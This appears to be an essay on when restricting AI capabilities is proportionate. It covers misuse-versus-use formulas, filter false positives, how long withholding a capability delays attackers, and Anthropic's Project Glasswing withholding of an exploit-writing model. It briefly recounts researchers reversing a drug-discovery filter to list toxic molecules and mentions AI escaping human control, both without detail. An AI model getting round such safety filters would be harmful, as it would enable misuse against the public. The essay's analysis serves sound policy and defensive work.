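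The numbers stand for judgements that somebody has to defend. Critics object that free speech and personal dignity have no common measure. Alexy replies that the constitution supplies a shared point of view, so only ordinary disagreement remains. I think this works for judges but doesn't apply well to a company's rules, because a company and its users haven't agreed on a constitution.

Canadian laws almost never fail at the final balancing step. The Department of Justice Canada counts one case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which a law passed every earlier step in the Supreme Court and then failed this one. A law that passes the comparison with milder measures is therefore nearly always upheld, which is a good reason to examine that comparison most closely when a developer or legislator proposes to withhold an AI capability.

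In Canada the government has to prove its case for a restriction on the balance of probabilities, meaning its claims are more likely true than not. It needs scientific evidence where such evidence exists. Where the evidence is inconclusive and no one could develop better evidence, reason and logic may be enough. The government should also be able to explain why it rejected less intrusive measures.

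The limit must also be precise enough for people to know what the rule is. AI safeguards fit this requirement badly because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, detection often works best when its details, and sometimes its existence, stay secret, much as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. A developer can partly solve this by publishing what it forbids and keeping its detection methods secret. But an honest user whose request the classifier flags by mistake still can't find out why.

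### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a measure's expected costs and benefits, usually in money, and favours the option with the largest surplus. It can give a different result from a proportionality test on the same facts. A ministry's savings are a benefit like any other in cost-benefit analysis, while Canadian courts have traditionally refused to accept cost or convenience alone as a reason to limit a right. Enough small gains to many people can also outweigh a ruinous loss to a few, unless the analyst adds a rule against it. A law can also pass every step of the proportionality test without being the best option available, because judges leave that choice to the legislature.

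The precautionary principle concerns what to do before the evidence is in. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a risk to prove that it is acceptable, whereas proportionality puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. A measure against an uncertain harm may still be proportionate if the harm is bad enough and the measure mild enough. Canadian judges come closest to precaution when they accept a "reasonable apprehension of harm" in place of scientific proof.

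Much of the international debate about "red lines" for AI favours precaution. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the proposals mostly concern capabilities and would make developers show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability. The twenty jurisdictions' own rules, however, contain 90 prohibitions on uses of AI, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Only one prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking ability. Regulators face a trade-off, because they can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

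### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell designed their framework for AI. Given the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, they set three conditions under which restricting a capability is warranted despite its cost to honest users:

- Measures at the later steps of the Misuse Chain don't work well enough. Nuclear weapons are their example: defence against them is difficult and retaliation could escalate, so states try to stop them from spreading.
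- The harm from misuse is large. It can be large compared with the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs. It can also be large in absolute terms. In 2021 two researchers reversed a filter in a drug-discovery program and left it running for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed over 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The legitimate benefits of such programs may still be greater, but the danger justifies spending a lot on a precise safeguard.
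- A targeted restriction exists, one that takes little from legitimate users. For a toxin program, the developer could block results above a threshold of toxicity and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exception.

These conditions overlap with the legal test. The condition about later steps is a kind of necessity test, and the other two belong to the balancing step. However, a restriction has to pass every step of a proportionality test, and it isn't clear whether it has to meet all of these conditions. They appear together in the 2023 paper and in Anderljung and Hazell's journal version with von Knebel. But in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (2023), a summary for a wider audience, Anderljung and Hazell wrote that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. It is better to require all of them, because otherwise a very large harm could excuse a blunt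 restriction even where a milder measure would have worked.

To weigh a particular measure, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses × average harm of a misuse) ÷ (number of uses × average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (chance of flagging a misuse × share of its harm removed) ÷ (chance of flagging a use × share of its value removed)

The harm and the value should include effects on other people. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, so a spam filter also helps keep email useful for everyone. Similarly, keeping academics away from the best models hinders their own work and also leaves fewer people to examine those models for faults.

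The numerators multiply to the harm that the measure averts, which is the number of misuses, times the chance of catching each, times the harm removed from each one caught. The denominators multiply to the benefit that legitimate users lose. The product is therefore harm averted divided by benefit lost, and a measure does more good than harm when this ratio is above 1.

The 2023 paper's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio inverts its formula. The definition divides the percentage fall in the value of uses by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse. Anderljung and Hazell must have intended the formula, since elsewhere they say that a measure that barely affects legitimate use has a high ratio. Anyone who applies the verbal definition will reject good filters and approve bad ones.

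### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests of some kind. A thousand are misuses that do 200 units of harm each, and the other 999,000 are legitimate and worth 1 unit each. The developer adds a filter that flags 90% of the misuses and 5% of the legitimate uses. Flagging a misuse prevents half its harm on average, since some misusers rephrase the request and get through. Flagging a legitimate use removes 30% of its value on average, since many honest users find another way.

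The Value Ratio, which is the harm from misuse divided by the benefit from use, is 200,000 ÷ 999,000, or about 0.2. Refusing every request would therefore lose about five times as much value as it saved. But the filter prevents 45% of the harm (0.9 × 0.5) and loses 1.5% of the benefit (0.05 × 0.3), a ratio of 30. Multiplying this by the Value Ratio gives 6.0, so the filter prevents about six times as much harm as it loses in benefit (90,000 units against 14,985).

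The filter passes even though it stops 49,950 legitimate requests along with 900 misuses, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image prompts to produce many more false alarms than correct flags, and counted this against them. False alarms are a real drawback, but they aren't decisive when each misuse does 200 times as much harm as each legitimate use does good.

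So far the example assumes that misusers stopped by the filter can't get help elsewhere. If four in five could get equal help elsewhere, stopping them would prevent nothing, because a restriction averts only the marginal risk, and the harm averted would fall to 18,000. Suppose also that a user-facing tool, such as login codes, has already removed 30% of the harm without burdening legitimate users.

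| Situation | Harm averted by the filter | Benefit lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers have no alternative | 90,000 | 14,985 | 6.0 |
| Four in five misusers get equal help elsewhere | 18,000 | 14,985 | 1.2 |
| The same, and a tool has already removed 30% of the harm | 12,600 | 14,985 | 0.84 |

In the last row, honest users lose more from the filter than it adds in protection. The filter also fails the strict necessity test. The tool protects people whichever model the attacker used, so on its own it removes 60,000 units of harm, more than three times what the filter removes once misusers can switch to other models, and honest users lose nothing. Someone who looked only at the filter would have seen a ratio of 1.2 and approved it.

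The result depends heavily on the assumption that four in five misusers have an alternative. If none did, the filter would avert more harm than the tool, and adding it to the tool would still avert 63,000 units, about four times the loss it would cause. A developer defending a filter should find out how easily people can get the same help elsewhere before spending months on making the filter slightly more accurate.

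### What the formula leaves out

An average estimated from past misuses can leave out rare catastrophes. Suppose each misuse in the example also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 100 million units of harm. The average harm would rise from 200 units to 1,200, and every ratio in the table would be six times as high. But a record of a thousand misuses would have only about a 1% chance of including such a case, so a developer who estimated the average from that record would almost certainly leave out this risk.

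The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. The total is the same whether the 49,950 flagged requests come from people all over the world, each of whom gets one annoying refusal a year, or almost entirely from penetration testers, who get one every few minutes. Anderljung and Hazell suggest acting on patterns across many requests. If flags were independent, requiring three in a row would pick out 73% of misusers and only about one honest user in 8,000. But flags aren't independent, because a penetration tester asks for the same sort of thing all day. A rule that ignores isolated false alarms therefore concentrates the remaining ones on the people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse.

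The formula also leaves out rights. It can count a joke, a political cartoon and a woman's question about a medicine her government doesn't want her to take as one unit of value each. Someone who uses the formula can give the cartoon more units, but the formula can't determine how many it should get. In the *Titanic* case, by contrast, the court considered particular insults to a particular man in context, and reached opposite results for two words from the same magazine.

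There is also no term for uncertainty, whereas Alexy's formula has a reliability factor that lowers the weight of an interest when the factual claims behind it are uncertain. In the example, where four in five misusers can go elsewhere, the ratio is 1.2 when the filter flags 5% of legitimate uses and almost exactly 1 when it flags 6%. Nobody estimates the harm of an average misuse to within a fifth, so a ratio of 1.2 doesn't settle whether the filter is worthwhile. A ratio of 50 would stay above 1 even if the estimates were far off.

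Finally, when two measures both pass, the ratio doesn't show which is better. A very cautious filter that caught only 10% of misuses and 0.1% of uses would have a ratio of 33, far better than 6, but it would avert only 10,000 units of harm instead of 90,000. The formula also leaves out the cost of building and running the safeguard and the loss of privacy when a company reads what people type, although Anderljung and Hazell mention both money and privacy as downsides of intervening. The formula is still useful for showing which facts matter, and especially for catching restrictions that sound sensible but do more harm than good, though I wouldn't trust it in a close case.

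### Extraordinary interventions and the burden of proof

When the estimates are poor, a lot depends on what happens if nobody can prove anything. Kapoor and Narayanan address this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written in reply to calls for the US government to stop companies from releasing dangerous AI. They describe a spectrum of "extraordinary" government interventions, marked by three features:

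- Precaution. The government restricts an activity because of harm that it expects, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs.
- A burden on people who aren't directly responsible. A ban on releasing a model falls on the company and its honest users, while the wrongdoer is someone else.
- Bypassing the normal process. The government acts through emergency declarations or executive orders, without the democratic checks that usually apply.

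An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three features, and none of them rules it out. The more of them it has, the stronger its justification must be. The necessity test also matters here, because an intervention is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative could deal with the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing of models before release one of the less extraordinary interventions, and think it could help defenders by giving them time to prepare. They regard export controls on AI chips as modest. A licensing system that gave officials lasting control over which models anyone may release would be far more extraordinary.

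A 1995 bill shows how a legislature can narrow a restriction. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions, so it didn't burden chemistry teachers.

This rule is sensible, and stricter than the Canadian one, which makes the government prove its case but doesn't raise the standard of proof. I am least convinced by the part about burdens on people who aren't directly responsible. Laws routinely impose such burdens, often for good reasons. American banks, for example, bear most of the cost of credit-card fraud, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI developers should bear some of the cost of misuse. The objection is much stronger when the burden falls on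 honest users, who usually can't prevent the misuse.

The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes the other side in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, though he admires Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that AI is a "normal" technology. He agreed in May 2026 that the American economy fitted it: growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and even radiologists, whose jobs had seemed at risk, were seeing more work and better pay. But he asks what follows if the argument is wrong. Many technologists expect AI systems to start building better AI systems, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this by 2028 at 60%. Cars changed the world without being able to improve themselves, but if AI systems can do so, their abilities could grow faster than laws and institutions can adapt.

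According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because even its developers don't foresee its new abilities, including dangerous ones in hacking and biology, and that the government must therefore be willing to keep some products off the market. If developers don't know what a model can do until they have built it, and attackers can use it on the day of its release, then a government that waits for demonstrated harm will always act too late. If those who want a restriction must prove that it is justified, uncertainty about a model's dangers favours release, and Thompson has a point that this is a strange rule for a technology that regularly surprises its makers.

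Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions will delay access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to maintain the restrictions. They also complain that Thompson doesn't specify the measures he has in mind. They want anyone who favours extraordinary intervention to say where it would stop, for example whether it would extend to open-weight models, official approval of every release, or limits on where AI researchers may travel.

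Part of Thompson's case also supports less than it seems to. The prospect of AI that improves itself is a reason to limit what companies build and how they use it internally. It is hardly a reason to refuse a user's request for an exploit, since a refusal does nothing to slow the research. Unforeseen abilities are a better argument for restricting users, but mainly for a limited time, because testing and experience reduce the ignorance that justified the restriction. A legislature could require a short delay for testing before each major release. The delay would be somewhat precautionary, but it would inconvenience honest users little and go through the normal process. An open-ended power to keep models off the market needs much better evidence than Thompson's argument from ignorance can provide.

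## Whether withholding works when others have the capability

In the worked example, a filter's benefits barely outweighed its drawbacks once four in five misusers could get equal help elsewhere. Delaying a release has the same weakness, so a developer who wants to hold a model back has to know what the next best model can do and how long it will stay behind.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning what they add to the misuse that closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For each kind of misuse, an analyst has to:

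1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk once the existing misuse and defences are taken into account.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
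6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Some researchers had shown, for example, that open models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that the danger had grown.

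The steps work just as well for a decision to keep a model private, as long as the analyst measures how much a release would add to the models that rivals already sell or give away. The answer can change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues gave a low estimate of the added risk from automated searches for software flaws because attackers had long had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and because defenders could use AI too. But under the sixth step they listed the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 both assumptions were in doubt.

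The framework's acknowledged limits are that it doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, six months after the announcement, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train it. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any misuse, because GPT-2 may have been less useful to propagandists than OpenAI feared.

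### How long a lead lasts

Some people want to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands permanently. They argue that advanced models could soon help a novice attack a power grid or make a pathogen, that enough people would try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the argument's premises but thinks a lasting ban would both fail and damage people's freedom.

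Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a handful of enormous computing clusters. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, may need a world-class cluster at first and only a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. As the amount shrank, inspectors would have to search more people and would catch less.

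In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used the scores of more than 5,000 open models to find that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. He warns that developers may tune models to the tests, and the models on his list are weak by current standards. Still, a decline at anything like that rate would make a rule that covers only large models ineffective.

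Toner thinks opponents of restriction too often stop there, even though the danger remains. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can help power companies rework their security, build the new abilities into ordinary defensive software before attackers have them, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release and by forecasting a dangerous ability before it arrives. She therefore favours limited, targeted delays but opposes permanent ones.

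Toner acknowledges that this could fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or repairs could take longer than the buffer lasts. She also limits the argument to misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt in time to AI systems that escaped human control.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint". Controls on nuclear weapons could work, at enormous cost, because enriched uranium is hard to do without, but AI has no such material. If withholding is the main defence and somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, everyone it protected is exposed at once, and worse off for not having prepared. Resilience relies on several defences, so the others still work if one fails.

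Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet. In response to computer worms, software makers paid people to report flaws, tested more and patched faster, and freely available fuzzing tools became part of the defence. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was rough, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take down large shopping sites and search engines.

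Their objection is a good argument against relying on withholding, but a weaker one against withholding for a few months while people make repairs, and they concede that restricting access might help in the short run. The two positions are therefore close, since in both the value of the delay depends mostly on how defenders use it.

Estimates of how long restrictions can delay access have converged on months. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to buy a few months at most, because they judge, without measuring the gap, that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic expected in June 2026 that systems like its most capable hacking model could be widely available, including to criminals, within six to twelve months (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*). Intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries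 warned that month that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). Several signatories sell security products and gain from urgency, but the intelligence agencies don't.

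Rival developers can match a withheld capability sooner than open-weight models do. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and at first gave only selected testers access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic had withheld a model for similar reasons five months earlier. Withholding can thus still work after a second developer catches up, but only until a developer with an equally capable model chooses not to restrict it.

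### Project Glasswing

The model Anthropic withheld was Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. It could find unknown flaws in software and write working exploits for them with little or no human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Many of them run power, water, health care or communications systems.

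The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. He thought the decision to warn defenders first was in many ways what security researchers had long asked for. But he complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone else to judge the decision, and had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms.

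Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of its findings were serious. Human experts, most from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, including some that nobody had checked independently, and the maintainers had patched 75.

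Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, it had probably missed some patches released without a public notice, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws not yet fixed, so the true average is probably longer.

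The later figures cover flaws of every severity. Alan Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May count on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count in November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
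| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and counted about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if no new ones arrived. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are false alarms, some describe flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some patches. But a patch doesn't protect people until they install it.

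Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, judges the record more harshly. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result damning. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the 217 includes only entries marked as fixed in its public ledger, a narrower measure than the 629 patches on its dashboard, and because nearly 33,000 of the findings had not yet reached any maintainer.

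He also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful programme would also produce low numbers, because details usually come out after a fix exists. By November, the ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Garrity had warned that the longer findings were held up, the more likely other people were to find and fix the same flaws. If that explains the duplicates, other people's tools were already finding much of what Anthropic's found.

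### What public models could already do

Two companies that sell AI security services tested that directly in April, using the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reported that his company, AISLE, isolated the vulnerable code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, only one model worked out the whole chain of reasoning, and another wrongly classified the code as sound.

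AISLE gave the models a big head start by showing them the right function, since the harder task for an attacker is finding it among hundreds of thousands of files. Most of the models also still reported the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE showed them the repaired code, so a maintainer who relied on them would spend much of the day on false alarms. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* mainly criticizes people for citing the test as proof that anyone could point a cheap model at a large codebase and get Mythos's results, which Fort hadn't claimed.

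Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test closer to real work. The company ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a free coding agent that divided each file into sections and searched them one by one. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and another in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly succeeded on the two remaining cases. Scanning a file cost less than $30. However, Vidoc's staff chose which files to scan, and they didn't try to build the full attacks.

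Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research institute's review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was about three months ahead. This suggests that Anthropic led in writing exploits by roughly four months, with a wide margin of error.

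Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase in flaws found was due to Mythos Preview itself. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a useful check because its maintainers had already gone over it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantage in searching was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws matter.

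Anyone with some skill and a modest budget could already search for flaws without the model that Anthropic withheld. Withholding it made a difference because far fewer people could turn flaws into reliable attacks.

### What the delay bought

The delay gave large software makers several months to find serious flaws in their own code with a better tool than attackers had. Repairs to a browser or a cloud service protect everyone who uses it. A company that sees its partner find hundreds of flaws also has a reason to look for its own. During those months, the delay also kept the best tool for writing exploits away from people who would have used it on flaws that software makers had announced but users had not yet patched.

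Glasswing was limited mainly by a shortage of people to check its findings. Anthropic had outside firms check findings before reporting them, and by October it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This shifts the checking to maintainers, who had already complained of having too much of it. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

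Companies that owned their code and paid their engineers were far better at patching flaws than open-source maintainers, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. That split was a poor fit for the problem, since by May Anthropic was reporting that the hard part was checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

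The benefits also went first to organisations that were already fairly well defended. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told IT Brew (*Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*) that operators of critical infrastructure have great difficulty patching their systems, and that it was unclear how much organisations with few resources would gain. She also asked whether AI companies should decide whom to invite.

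Anthropic ended the strictest form of the restriction in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with a fallback for flagged requests. Extending it would probably have done little more for open-source software by then, because maintainers were shorter on time than on access to the model.

### Withheld weaknesses in cryptography

In the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI also found flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. Their decisions about what to publish depended largely on whether anyone was relying on the broken system. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published openly in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in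 use.

ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that the attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process the next day. Willison (2026) reposted a comment by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was moving to new standards.

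The later findings concern cryptography that protects the internet now. In a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December 2026, the two companies disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. They described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and had already been approved by the US standards body. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

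Secrecy hinders defenders less here than it would have in Glasswing. A maintainer can't repair a flaw without knowing what it is, so Anthropic had to share each finding with somebody. A bank can protect itself against the cryptographic weaknesses by adopting the new standards, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Publishing the details would therefore help defenders little, and it would help attackers target everyone who hadn't yet switched.

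Withholding still has drawbacks. Outside cryptographers could check the HAWK result, and its designers acted within a day. Only a small circle can check the December findings, so organisations have to decide how urgently to spend money based on the word of two companies and a government. Other laboratories also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. If the weaknesses affect encryption itself, moving to new standards won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

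Keeping results secret is also different from stopping the research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography, and reports that the companies' statement suggests they are continuing. The case for a pause is that a finding can't leak if nobody has made it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the companies cited in their statement, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

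Her argument is persuasive if other groups are close to the same results. They probably are, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. A pause would then mostly determine who learns of a weakness first. Pausing would make more sense if one laboratory were years ahead, but the estimates of AI leads give no reason to think that one is.

### When a temporary restriction is worth its cost

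The value of a delay comes from the repairs that defenders finish before attackers catch up. Suppose that defenders fix *f* flaws a month during the delay, that each flaw left open would cost *h* when attackers get the capability, and that legitimate users lose *c* for every month they go without it. If the developer withholds the capability for *D* months and attackers could get it elsewhere after *L* months, then:

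Net benefit = (*h* × *f* × the smaller of *D* and *L*) − (*c* × *D*)

Take a loss of 10 units for each open flaw and of 300 units for each month without the capability.

| Attackers catch up after | Flaws fixed a month | Developer withholds for | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40 | 6 months | 2,400 | 1,800 | +600 |
| 6 months | 15 | 6 months | 900 | 1,800 | −900 |
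| 3 months | 40 | 6 months | 1,200 | 1,800 | −600 |
| 3 months | 40 | 3 months | 1,200 | 900 | +300 |

The calculations leave out attacks that the delay would prevent rather than postpone, which is a point in favour of delay. They also leave out attackers who already have the capability, such as some governments, which is a point against it. Even with these omissions, the calculations show what a temporary restriction needs.

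Withholding an ability works only if the developer has a real lead in that particular ability. Mythos Preview had a real lead in writing exploits but a doubtful one in finding flaws, so the evidence supported withholding exploit writing much more strongly than flaw finding. An announcement that a model is dangerous doesn't establish a lead, and neither does a high score on a test that rival models also pass.

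Defenders also have to be able to use the time for repairs, or the delay mostly postpones the same attacks. The example breaks even at 30 fixes a month, and below that rate a longer lead increases the loss. Funding maintainers, report checking and patch installation raises *f* during the delay and continues to help afterwards. Giving access to individual security professionals vetted by the developer can raise *f* and lower *c*.

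A delay in releasing an AI capability should end once attackers can get the capability elsewhere, because after that it hinders honest users and protects nobody. Anthropic made the general release of its strongest models conditional on developing better safeguards, which is reasonable but lets the company decide when the condition is met. Companies that choose their own partners also have commercial reasons to keep a product exclusive. Governments can be just as slow to lift restrictions, whether they request them or order them, as the US did with export controls on AI models in June 2026. Announcing an end date at the start, and requiring a fresh justification for any extension, guards against unnecessary delays by both companies and governments. The restriction should end early if someone else releases a comparable model without it, since attackers would then have the tool and defenders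 who followed the rules would not.

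## What restrictions cost legitimate users

A delay is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefit honest users lose in the meantime. Outsiders find that loss hard to estimate because it varies so much between users. A novelist may never be refused, while a malware analyst may be refused many times a day.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

An analyst removing malicious software from a hospital's network needs to know how the program hides and how it survives a restart. Someone writing such a program asks the same questions in the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the same problem in biology. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash.

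A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it stops, because misusers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and a classifier catches 99% of misuses and wrongly flags only 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 misuses and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct. In general,

Share of flags that are correct = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

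where *p* is the share of requests that are misuses, *t* the share of misuses that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *t*. Catching every misuse would add a single correct flag in the example. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one honest request in 10,000.

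A filter like this can still be worth having if each misuse is harmful enough. But a single flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it, so a developer that suspended accounts after one flag would mostly punish honest customers.

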